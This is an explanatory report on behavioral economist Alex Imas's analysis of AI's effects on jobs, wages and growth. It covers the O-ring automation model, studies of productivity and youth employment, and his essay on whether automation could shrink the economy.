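# Alex Imas on AI, jobs and the future of human labor

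## Who Alex Imas is and how he models a job

Alex Imas is a behavioral economist, which means he studies how people actually make choices. He writes about what artificial intelligence will do to jobs, wages and the demand for human work. Chicago Booth's *AI Makes Labor Cheap And Human Touch More Valuable* (2026) lists him as professor of behavioral science, economics and applied AI at the University of Chicago. He is on leave from that post and became Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind in May 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Google sells AI, so his employer has a stake in what the public concludes about AI and jobs. In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Tiku (2026) quoted the labor researcher Molly Kinder, who expects hires like Imas to push for more data but thinks the public will lose out if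 they can't speak freely.

Imas wrote most of the essays he is known for in this debate before he joined DeepMind. In his newsletter, *Ghosts of Electricity*, he published "What is the impact of AI on productivity?" in January 2026, "Someday we will all be artists" in February, and an essay on automation and jobs with Soumitra Shukla in March. At DeepMind, he published *Economic Policy for AGI* with Julian Jacobs in July 2026 and *The Economics of Intelligence* with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg in October 2026.

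### Why an exposure score is not a forecast

Economists say AI substitutes for workers when it does work that an employer used to pay a person for, so the employer needs less human labor. AI complements workers when it does part of the work and makes the human part more valuable. A job is a collection of tasks, and the same software can substitute for a person at one task and complement them at another. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas and Shukla give the example of a project manager who hands time sheets and slide decks to AI. The manager no longer does those tasks, but becomes more valuable to the firm if the spare hours go into better ideas.

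Much of their essay objects to how people read exposure scores. Exposure measures how many of a job's tasks AI could speed up or perform. The best-known estimates come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, who called a task directly exposed if access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half. They estimated that around 80 percent of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and roughly 19 percent could see half or more. This definition doesn't measure whether jobs will disappear, because somebody still has to do a task that takes half as long.

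That distinction is usually lost on social media. Shortly before the essay appeared, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a dashboard ranking major occupations by exposure. It was a weekend project, and the scores were a language model's quick ratings of how digital each job is. Users of X shared it as a forecast of job losses, and Karpathy had to explain that he had never meant it as one, as he had already made clear on the site. Imas and Shukla write that people who hear a job is "80% exposed" picture 80 percent of it vanishing.

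The usual index treats the effect of AI on a job as a linear function of the share of its tasks that AI can do. That only works if the tasks are separable, meaning that automating one doesn't affect how well the worker does the others. Imas and Shukla think tasks are almost certainly not separable in most real jobs, because they depend on one another like the steps in a recipe.

### The O-ring model

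Their alternative goes back to Michael Kremer, who in 1993 described production as a chain of steps in which one bad step ruins the whole product. He named the theory after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) applied the idea to a single worker's job and asked what happens when a firm automates part of it. Imas admits to having been obsessed with the paper for months.

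Take a job with n tasks and a worker with h hours to spend. The quality of each task is the worker's productivity, a, times the hours that go into it. Output is the product of all the qualities, so a zero anywhere gives zero overall. Because the qualities multiply, the worker does best by splitting the time evenly, and each task gets h/n hours:

output before automation = (ah/n)^n

The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ, for a fixed rent per task. Suppose it automates k of the tasks. The worker now spreads the same hours over the n−k tasks that are left:

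output after automation = θ^k × (ah/(n−k))^(n−k)

Comparing the two lines shows that output rises whenever

θ > (ah/n) × ((n−k)/n)^((n−k)/k)

The first factor on the right is the quality the worker used to reach on each task, and the other factor is always less than one. So total output can rise even if the machine is worse at its task than the person it replaces, because the person then does everything else better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism, and Imas and Shukla call it the focus effect.

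Suppose, in an example made for this report and not one of theirs, that a job has four tasks and ah equals 4, so that each task has a quality of 1 and output is 1. The firm automates one task with a machine of quality 0.8, a fifth worse than the worker. The worker can then spend a third more time on each remaining task, and output rises to 0.8 × (4/3)^3, or about 1.90. If the machine's quality were below the break-even level of about 0.42, the firm would turn it down even if it were free. This is one reason a firm might not automate a task that AI can do, but only poorly.

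An exposure index would have scored this job at 25 percent. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that, for jobs like this one, linear indices overstate displacement and labor income can rise under partial automation.

When output per worker rises, the number of workers a firm wants depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity customers buy when the price changes by one percent, given here as a positive number. Imas and Shukla imagine a calculator maker with ten workers, each of whom goes from making one calculator a day to making ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs. If lower prices increase sales more than tenfold, the firm hires more workers.

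If the price in the four-task example falls in proportion to the gain in output per worker while wages stay the same, employment changes by a factor of 1.90^(elasticity − 1). The occupation loses about 27 percent of its workers if the elasticity is 0.5, stays the same size if it is 1, and grows by about 38 percent if it is 1.5. The calculation leaves out the machine's rent and counts better output as more output, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

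The technology is identical in all three cases. The outcome depends on how customers respond, which economists mostly don't know. In June 2026 Imas told Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that the profession lacks data on consumer demand elasticities and needs a "Manhattan Project for data". This is a major limitation of the model, because nobody can yet supply the elasticity it needs for most occupations.

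### Truckers before consultants

Besides elasticity, Imas and Shukla add a variable of their own, the number of tasks in a job, which they call its dimensionality. It matters partly because a firm that automates one task out of twenty still needs a person for the other nineteen, while automating the only task in a job eliminates the job.

Firms will push hardest to automate narrow jobs, those with few tasks, including ones where AI does nothing yet but is getting close. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million, including software, integration and staff training. If that is the only task the worker still does, the firm eliminates the job's whole wage bill. If nineteen others remain, the firm spends the same $10 million and keeps paying the worker.

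Imas and Shukla worry more about truck drivers than management consultants, even though consultants score high on exposure and drivers do not. Roughly 3 million Americans drive trucks, many of them in their fifties and without a college degree. Long-haul drivers mostly do one task, moving the truck safely from one place to another, while other people handle logistics and loading. Warehouse jobs such as picking, packing and sorting are similarly narrow, and firms abroad already run "dark warehouses" around the clock with hardly any staff. A consultant does research, data analysis, slides, client calls and strategy, and spends a good deal of time reassuring clients, so AI that drafts the slides leaves more time for the client.

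As evidence on trucking, they cite Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics, which by March 2026 were running large pilots and some commercial services on constrained routes. This fits the claim about incentives, since money is going into automating a job with one dominant task, but it is limited evidence about drivers' jobs. The prediction is about employment, and it would be supported if carriers on those routes hired fewer long-haul drivers while consulting firms kept hiring. More driverless trucks on the road would not be enough, because freight demand might grow too.

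Counting tasks may also be the wrong way to measure a job's safety, because the number depends on how finely one divides the job; driving in city traffic could be one task or thirty. In *The task is not the job*, a reply to Imas in Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano asks how hard it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. Travel agents searched for flights, compared hotels and issued tickets, all of which were easy to separate from the human agent. Employment in the trade is now more than 60 percent below its dot-com peak. The agents who survived moved into planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Accountants also had a long list of tasks that looked easy to automate, but there are still 1.6 million accountants and auditors, because the person who interprets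 the tax law for a client also signs the audit and carries the legal exposure. On this view, the consultant's seven or eight tasks offer protection only if clients won't take the analysis from a machine and the advice from somebody else.

The $10 million example also prices each task as a separate project, a weakness that matters more as AI gets more general. Separate pricing suits a warehouse robot, but a company might buy one general-purpose model to do a consultant's research, analysis and slides. Patel made a related point in the interview with Imas, saying that an AI that can do everything a software engineer does could probably do many other white-collar jobs. If that is right, having many tasks protects a consultant for less time than the March essay implies.

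### Which tasks go

The O-ring model assumes all workers are equally good, so it can't show who qualifies for a job once part of it is gone. Autor and Thompson build *Beyond Job Displacement* around that question. They begin with two kinds of clerk whose jobs seemed equally likely to disappear forty years ago. Accounting software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and wages rose 39 percent while employment fell 32 percent. Scanners and stock systems took over inventory clerks' tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left them counting and shelving. Almost anyone could do that work, and employment grew 175 percent while wages fell 13 percent.

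Autor and Thompson studied 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018, measuring expertise by how specialized the vocabulary in their task descriptions was. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 percent. This is a correlation from before modern AI, but it rests on far more evidence than a pair of anecdotes. The data also show a pattern that the focus effect can't produce on its own. With elastic demand, Imas and Shukla expect pay and employment to rise together, while Autor and Thompson expect them to move in opposite directions because automation changes the supply of people who can do the work as well as the demand for it.

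Autor and Thompson note that Amazon's inventory systems first took the thinking out of warehouse jobs, and that the company now hopes to replace more than half a million of those jobs with robots over the coming decades. The remaining jobs could be scarcer, more technical and better paid. Imas and Shukla would agree that they could be scarcer. A trucker who stays on to look after the freight while the truck drives itself has instead lost the skilled part of the job, and should expect lower pay even if the job survives.

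Joshua Gans, who co-wrote the O-ring paper, sees no need to pick a side. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, he tells forecasters to start from exposure and then ask what expertise remains, whether the freed attention improves quality, how elastic demand is, and whether the firm will redraw the job. The last question complicates the use of dimensionality, because firms partly decide how many tasks a job has. A hospital whose AI reads scans can have one radiologist handle both the consultations and the oversight of the model, or it can split that work between two specialists. Splitting it creates narrower jobs, which Imas and Shukla expect firms to automate next.

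### More valuable until suddenly not

A reader commenting on the March essay drew a conclusion that Imas and Shukla had not. If firms gain most from automating the last task, they will wait until they can automate the rest of the job and then replace the worker overnight. For white-collar workers, the reader wrote, this would mean becoming "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not."

The formula supports the reader's view, at least under some conditions. We can see this in the four-task job by having the machine do three of the tasks and comparing output with and without a person on the fourth as machine quality improves.

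| Machine quality θ | Output with a person on the last task | Output with no person | What the person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 3.5 | 171.5 | 150.1 | 21.4 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

The worker reaches a quality of 4 by spending the whole day on one task. If the price of the output holds steady, the worker's contribution grows ninefold as the machine's quality improves from 1 to 3, then drops to zero by 4. The job ends during that drop, when the contribution falls below the wage, even though the machine improved smoothly throughout. If prices instead fall as fast as output grows, the worker's contribution shrinks steadily as a share of revenue, from 75 percent to 50 to 25 to zero, with no initial rise. So workers in fields with very elastic demand stand to gain the most before their jobs end, but they also get the least warning. Gans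 and Goldfarb find that automation decisions come in jumps even when quality improves smoothly, and Gans cautions that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, asked what happens past that point. In the June interview, Patel suggested that firms would eventually design production around AI workers who think thousands of times faster than people, and that humans would be hard to fit in. Trammell put this in O-ring terms. An error-prone machine can spoil a careful person's work today, but later a slow or error-prone person could spoil the machine's. The multiplication that protects workers now would then count against them. In the example, once θ reaches 5, keeping a human on the last task cuts output by a fifth.

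Imas replied that law firm clients want someone who stands behind the product and whom they can fire, and that licensing rules keep people in place regardless of how well they perform. Trammell thought all of this was temporary, because AI-run systems that work much better would tend to out-compete the others. Garicano gives the institutional argument more weight because the courts, registries and licensing bodies that hold human managers to account took centuries to build, and AI has no equivalent. That is a good reason to expect delay, but it doesn't answer Trammell's point about quality, which Imas did not dispute in the exchange.

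He has come closest to answering either objection in a formal model from October. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) sets up a toy economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators, in which competing firms can rent any number of AI copies at a fixed cost. Each agent has task skills and an ability to coordinate. In one run, the AI's task skills improve while its coordination stays just short of the best human's, and a firm that mixes people and AI gradually cuts its specialists from 4.58 to none. In another run, the AI's task skills stay fixed while its coordination improves, until AI-only firms undercut the human-only firms and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

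So Imas now accepts that displacement can be sudden, but he attributes this to competition between firms, whereas the reader attributed it to the last task inside a job. The October model averages skills across a firm's members instead of multiplying the tasks within one job, so it does little to strengthen or weaken the reader's case. It is closer to Trammell's. A firm's capacity to grow depends on how well its members coordinate on average, and a person who coordinates worse than the AI lowers that average. In the scenario where AI beats people at everything, the coordinators become unemployed, while the specialists keep work in a small niche market if their wages are low enough to compete with the cost of computing. Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts, and they don't consider what happens to jobs if AI improves beyond the threshold of superintelligence.

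When AI only matches the average person, all fourteen people in the toy economy keep their jobs, but the specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 because cheap AI copies push down the price of what people make. This result is in tension with the March essay, where the focus effect suggested that partial automation would usually raise pay. In a note of November 5, 2026, Imas wrote that AI's impact will probably show up in wages before employment.

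## What he concludes from studies of productivity and employment

Imas uses the O-ring model to show how a job could respond to automation, and published studies to see how jobs have responded so far. He keeps a running review of these studies, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), whose latest version covers research through March 2026. He drafts the summaries of new papers with help from language models and checks them by hand.

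He sorts the studies into micro and macro. Micro studies measure what AI does to a particular task or job, often by giving the tool to some workers and not others. Macro studies look for effects across many firms, in national statistics or in the labor market as a whole. In the original January version, most of the micro studies found gains, some above 50 percent, but the macro studies found little that anyone could confidently attribute to AI.

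### What the controlled studies found

In one of the largest micro studies, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a big software firm's call center as the firm introduced an AI assistant in stages. This let them compare agents who had the tool with agents still waiting for it. Imas reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour. The less experienced ones improved by 30 to 35 percent, while the most skilled gained almost nothing and sometimes did slightly worse work.

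Software developers showed a similar pattern. Cui and colleagues pooled three randomized trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, covering nearly 5,000 developers. Those with an AI coding tool completed 26 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), and junior developers gained the most. But the share of successful builds, in which the code compiles into a working program, fell by 5.5 percentage points, so some of the extra output was probably trial and error.

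Cruces and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI also narrows the performance gap between more and less educated people. They gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to solve, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4.1. Without the assistant, the more educated participants outscored the less educated by 0.55 standard deviations. With it, both groups did better and the gap shrank by about 75 percent, to 0.14. When everyone then did a follow-up exercise without AI, most of the original gap returned.

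So the assistant improved what people could produce with it much more than what they could do alone. Shen and Tamkin found a similar problem among 52 software engineers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Engineers with AI scored 50 percent on a later quiz, against 67 percent for those without it, and they finished the work only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance. The lowest scorers tended to hand the whole task to the AI, while those who asked it for explanations still learned most of what they would have learned without it.

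METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, produced the best-known negative result in 2025. It had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in codebases they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They were 19 percent slower with AI. They had expected it to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Imas calls this an important data point from a small sample. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The developers' misjudgment of AI's effect on their speed is more likely to last, and Imas uses it to question estimates that rely on workers' own reports of time saved, such as a St. Louis Fed calculation that AI had raised American productivity by up to 1.3 percent.

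The mammography trial in his review bears more directly on jobs. Gommers and colleagues randomized 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI support. Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. A hospital could use the spare hours to screen more women or to employ fewer radiologists, and we can't tell from the trial which it will choose.

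The same uncertainty applies to hiring novices. If AI helps beginners most, firms might hire more of them, but AI might also let senior colleagues do the beginners' tasks. Imas notes that a fall in entry-level headcount could mean that firms get similar output from fewer junior hours.

### Why national statistics lagged

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Imas thought in January that AI was repeating this pattern, partly because it helps less in ordinary workplaces than in experiments. Researchers tell participants to use the tool and often train them. In ordinary workplaces people decide for themselves whether to use it, and only 36 percent of workers in a Boston Consulting Group survey felt properly trained. Managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff. That could also explain why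 AI narrows gaps between workers in experiments but may widen them in the economy, since the people who would gain most from it aren't the ones using it most.

Bottleneck tasks also cause delay, because a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for the code review. Some of the time saved may never become output. In an earlier version of the review, Imas highlighted a suggestion by Humlum and Vestergaard that workers were taking the gains as leisure on the job.

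His remaining reason is the productivity J-curve, an idea from Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. Suppose ten employees each make one unit a week, and their firm takes two of them off production to rebuild its workflows around AI. Measured productivity falls by 20 percent, because official statistics still count all ten workers but don't count the new workflows as output. Once the workflows are finished, the two return to production and the ten employees make twelve units a week. Measured productivity rises by 50 percent from its low point, although the lasting gain over the original level is only 20 percent.

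Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such hidden investment in software and computer hardware would put the level of American productivity 15.9 percent above the official figure. The J-curve is hard to disprove as an account of AI, because weak productivity figures can mean that firms are still investing and strong ones that the investment has paid off. It needs separate evidence that firms are reorganizing around AI, for which Imas cites McElheran and colleagues.

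### The March 2026 update

In January, Imas guessed that AI would show up in the national figures "quite soon". In March he added a note to the top of the review saying that the newest data were showing signs of it, though he didn't consider them conclusive.

Imas had in mind two economists' readings of the 2025 data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its count of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000 (Fortune, 2026), while fourth-quarter economic growth was estimated at 3.7 percent. Healthy growth with so few added jobs means more output per worker. Erik Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity rose about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade, and argued that the J-curve had turned upward.

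Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, doubted that AI was visible in the aggregate data until March, when he changed his mind. According to his figures, which Imas reproduces, productivity grew 2.8 percent over one year and has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019. The 2.2 percent rate is the second-best for any business cycle since 1973, but only average for the postwar period, and half of those six years came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

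Productivity is output divided by hours worked, so these figures can't show what caused the rise. The review includes some evidence on the cause from inside firms. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate finance chiefs, whose answers imply that AI raised productivity in 2025 by about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services and 0.8 percent in finance and high-skill services. The acceleration Brynjolfsson describes is 1.3 percentage points, so at face value AI would account for between about a third and three-fifths of it. But when Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

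The word "signs" is therefore about as strong as the evidence allows. In an August piece for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), Chad Syverson, who helped develop the J-curve, still considered it early to judge AI's relationship with productivity.

### Canaries and the question of timing

On employment, Imas gives most weight to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The estimate controls for shocks to individual firms, so a hiring freeze that hit all of a company's jobs equally wouldn't explain the drop.

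Humlum and Vestergaard found nothing comparable in Denmark. They linked surveys of chatbot use to official records for 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out effects larger than 2 percent on earnings, hours or wages. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't change their hiring of early-career staff either. The estimates are precise but only run through December 2024.

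Frank and colleagues found that, in American data, the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began rising in early 2022, and that graduates from 2021 onward were already entering those occupations at lower rates. Both trends began before ChatGPT was released, so it can't have started them.

Imas took a position between these papers. He thought 2022 was "simply too early" for AI to affect jobs, because the models weren't good enough, but he expected Brynjolfsson and his coauthors to be proved right about an effect that started closer to 2024. The Canaries team gave that date some support in a February note, which reported that the link between exposure and falling employment became statistically significant only in 2024. A 2024 start would also make the Danish result less contradictory, since Humlum and Vestergaard would have had a year or less in which to detect an effect.

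### What he said in June

By his June interview with Patel, Imas sounded more sceptical. He cited the Yale Budget Lab, which tracks AI and employment, and said that across the whole economy "you really have to squint to see anything happening". He acknowledged that hiring of junior developers might be a little below trend, but said demand for senior ones was, if anything, up. When Patel asked about graduates who say they can't find computer science jobs, Imas replied, "I think that's anecdotal evidence."

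He was also wary of layoffs that companies blame on AI. He said that if investors come to see firms that aren't cutting staff as behind the times, firms may copy others' layoffs to keep up appearances, even when the cuts leave them worse off. If so, a layoff announcement is weak evidence about what AI can do.

The remark about the whole economy fits what he wrote in March. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a steep fall in their employment barely changes the total. His answer about graduates is harder to reconcile with the review. Someone who expects the Canaries study to prove right should also expect graduates in exposed fields to struggle to find a first job. One graduate's complaint is an anecdote, but Imas already had payroll data consistent with it, and SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent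 in early 2026. Economists disagree more about why graduates are struggling than about whether they are. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, for instance, concludes that AI exposure doesn't appear to be driving the weak market for young graduates.

### The evidence since June

In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with data through June. Since November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15 percent gap a year earlier. Nearly half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs rather than losses in the exposed ones. But an 11 percent fall is worse than the slower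 growth Imas described for junior developers.

Other parts of the update support him. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement across the economy, and they traced the gap to reduced hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave a job, by choice or not, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. A wave of AI layoffs would have had the opposite effect. The declines cluster in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI substitutes for labor in some jobs and complements it in others.

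The case that AI caused the decline is weaker. In the main sample, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how many college graduates each occupation employs, the gap shrank to 9 points, and with further controls it was 8 and no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates in general, or AI's effect may be concentrated in graduate work. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. The estimates that control for firm-level shocks have become more sensitive since the team improved its data. Those estimates pointed to 2024, so Imas's start date is now less certain.

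Tucker's work at the Census Bureau, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), makes the date even harder to defend. Using government employment records, Tucker found that hiring of 22-to-24-year-olds dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release in the most exposed industries and states. Employment there later fell by 12 percent. If Imas is right that the models were too weak in 2022, either the immediate drop had another cause or employers cut hiring in anticipation. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy. The better evidence for Imas is that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. That pattern fits a cause that gets stronger every year, as AI has, better than it fits a one-time shock.

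Studies of unemployment have found much less. The Yale Budget Lab's analysis of October 14 showed no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that new graduates' unemployment rate didn't spike in summer 2026, when they were entering the job market, compared with earlier summers. It also didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The results were the same when the count included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking or hadn't started.

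Some of this may fit with the Canaries gap, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop isn't unemployed. A Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), offers some evidence of this. Among new graduates from the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. These results are the best reason to think Imas was too quick to call the complaints anecdotal, but they conflict with those of Frank and colleagues, who found that graduates with more AI-exposed coursework were getting higher starting pay and finding jobs faster after ChatGPT.

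### Wages or jobs first?

One recent study supports the prediction in Imas's November note that AI would probably affect wages before employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written at the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using records of what people ask the AI model Claude to do. In the occupations with heavy use, they estimate a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. They estimate the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or roughly $4,800 each.

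Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the reverse: employers cut the number of young people they employed and hardly changed base pay. The missing juniors can't explain the Apollo result, because juniors earn less than their colleagues, so hiring fewer of them should raise an occupation's average pay. Edlich and Slok also find the losses mainly among the lowest earners, with a 24.3 percent decline for service workers and no significant effect at the top. This is odd, because AI use is heaviest among white-collar workers on middle and upper incomes. Until someone explains the mismatch, the study is weak evidence that wages will adjust before employment does.

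In November, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported the largest estimate in the debate. An analysis by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The analysts attribute the gap to people firms never hired, and name AI as a possible cause.

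A shortfall of that size is easy to see, but its cause is uncertain. Measuring it requires assuming that the old trend would have continued, and it starts in early 2023, before Imas thinks AI began to matter. If firms were mainly correcting for hiring too many people after the pandemic, white-collar hiring should recover as the correction ends. If AI is the main cause, the shortfall should keep growing, and fastest in the occupations where people use AI to automate the work.

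## Whether automation could shrink the economy, and how he answers other forecasts

The job losses in the data so far are much smaller than those in the most alarming forecasts. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a scenario, widely shared online, in which AI takes over white-collar work, people who lose their salaries spend less at other businesses, and the economy slumps. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he argued that legislation is too slow to keep up with AI, because Congress can take several years to act and another year or two of the current trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

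In the Citrini scenario, fast automation leaves many people out of work and the economy then shrinks. In his June interview with Patel, Imas found the job losses plausible but not the shrinking economy. He had already tested the idea that the economy would shrink in his essay *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, by assuming it was true and working out what else would have to be true.

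### Fish and coconuts

The essay opens with a parable that Imas credits to Tom Cunningham. On an island, a hundred workers catch fish and pick coconuts with nets and ladders that belong to ten owners. The workers spend everything they earn. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more.

Someone invents nets that fish by themselves. The workers all move to the coconut groves, fish gets cheaper, and the workers may end up better off. Then someone invents a coconut harvester, and the workers have no other jobs to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners still want only 200 between them, so most of the machines stand idle.

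Standard growth forecasts leave this possibility out. Many economists start from Hulten's theorem, under which the gain from improving an input equals its share of total costs. If a sector's labor accounts for 10 percent of GDP and AI makes that labor free, GDP rises by 10 percent. The calculation assumes that the economy adjusts smoothly and produces everything it can. Imas wanted to see what happens if firms produce only what they can sell.

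His model turns on the marginal propensity to consume, the fraction of an extra dollar of income that a person spends. Workers spend 0.9 of it and owners 0.2. The average for the whole economy, AMPC, depends on how income is divided between them. People also buy a baseline amount, κ0, whatever their income. Total spending is therefore κ0 plus AMPC times income, and since output (Y) equals both spending and income,

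Y = κ0 / (1 − AMPC)

Before advanced AI, labor's share of income is 0.60, so AMPC is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. With κ0 at 38, output is 38/0.38 = 100. Then AI cuts the labor share to 0.05 and prices fall by 30 percent. AMPC drops to 0.235 because nearly all income goes to people who spend little of it. Cheaper goods raise κ0 only to 40, since people already have most of what they want. Output falls by nearly half, to 40/0.765, or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

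### What the fall depends on

Imas also gives a threshold, the labor share below which output shrinks. If baseline consumption grows by a factor g, his numbers put the threshold at

(0.8 − 0.38g) / 0.7

The figures below follow from this formula; they aren't in his essay.

| Rise in baseline consumption | Labor share below which output shrinks | Output if the labor share falls to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
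| 0% | 0.60 | 50 |
| 5% | 0.57 | 52 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 75 |
| 100% | 0.06 | 99 |
| 150% | none | 124 |

Imas doubts a collapse partly because the labor share would have to fall "by a lot", but in his own example a small fall is enough. Baseline consumption there rises by about 5 percent, so output starts to shrink once the labor share falls from 0.60 to 0.57. A large fall is needed only if people respond to lower prices by buying much more.

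So the result depends more on how much the owners spend than on how far the labor share falls. In this version of the model, they spend 20 cents of each extra dollar and nobody invests the other 80. If they spent 58 cents instead, output would stay at 100 even with a labor share of 0.05.

Imas then adds investment. Normally, extra savings push interest rates down until firms want to borrow and invest the money. He supposes rates can't fall below some floor, such as zero, so part of the savings never becomes investment. In his example, firms initially invest 15 percent of output. After the labor share collapses, they would have to invest more than half of output to keep it at 100. Output instead falls to about 37. This is lower than in the version without investment because firms that expect fewer customers also let their stock of machines run down.

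One can reproduce the figure of 37 by assuming that firms keep investing 15 percent of their sales, however good the machines get. Patel found this assumption the hardest part to believe. It would mean that people had invented AGI and then saw no point in building more data centers to run it.

### Too little saving

The essay also covers "Robots Are Us", a paper by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which the economy shrinks for the opposite reason. That economy produces only "corn", which needs machines and software, and "prayers", which stand for personal services that only people can provide. People work and save when young and live off their savings when old.

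When software lasts longer, coders do well at first. But old code piles up, so firms have less reason to pay for new code. Coders' pay falls, many of them move into jobs providing prayers, and pay falls there too. Young people on lower wages save less, which leaves the next generation with fewer machines. In one simulation, national income rises 7.8 percent, then drops to 4.2 percent below where it started, while wages fall 25 percent and the capital stock falls 65 percent. If people save much more of their income, the same advance in software makes them permanently better off.

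Benzell interviewed Imas on his podcast (empiricrafting's *Alex Imas*) and pointed out that interest rates would be stuck at zero if demand collapsed, but would soar if the problem was a shortage of savings. Benzell would bet on the savings shortage. He conceded that it might not last, because one patient institution, such as the Catholic Church or Harvard's endowment, could keep reinvesting at those high rates until capital was plentiful again.

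### Why he doubts it, and what GDP leaves out

Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, because too many things would have to go wrong together. He sent the essay to Phil Trammell, who told him it was "pretty dumb" because the conditions were so implausible. Imas replied that this was the point of writing it.

The owners would have to reach a hard limit on what they want. People have kept finding new things to buy, such as air conditioning, foreign travel and video games, and advanced AI would probably add to the list. Imas has also studied why people value a good more when others can't have it. He told Benzell that a person can have enough ice cream, but that a company could always sell a rich customer something more exclusive. The owners would also have to leave their unspent money uninvested, and central banks and governments would have to do nothing useful about it. The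 parts of the economy that still needed people would also have to fail to absorb workers who lost jobs elsewhere.

The investment objection is the strongest of these, but it gives more reason to expect GDP to hold up than to expect workers to keep their incomes. If the island's owners kept building machines for their own projects, output would grow, but the hundred workers would still earn nothing. If the labor share fell from 0.60 to 0.05, output would have to grow twelvefold for workers as a group to earn what they used to.

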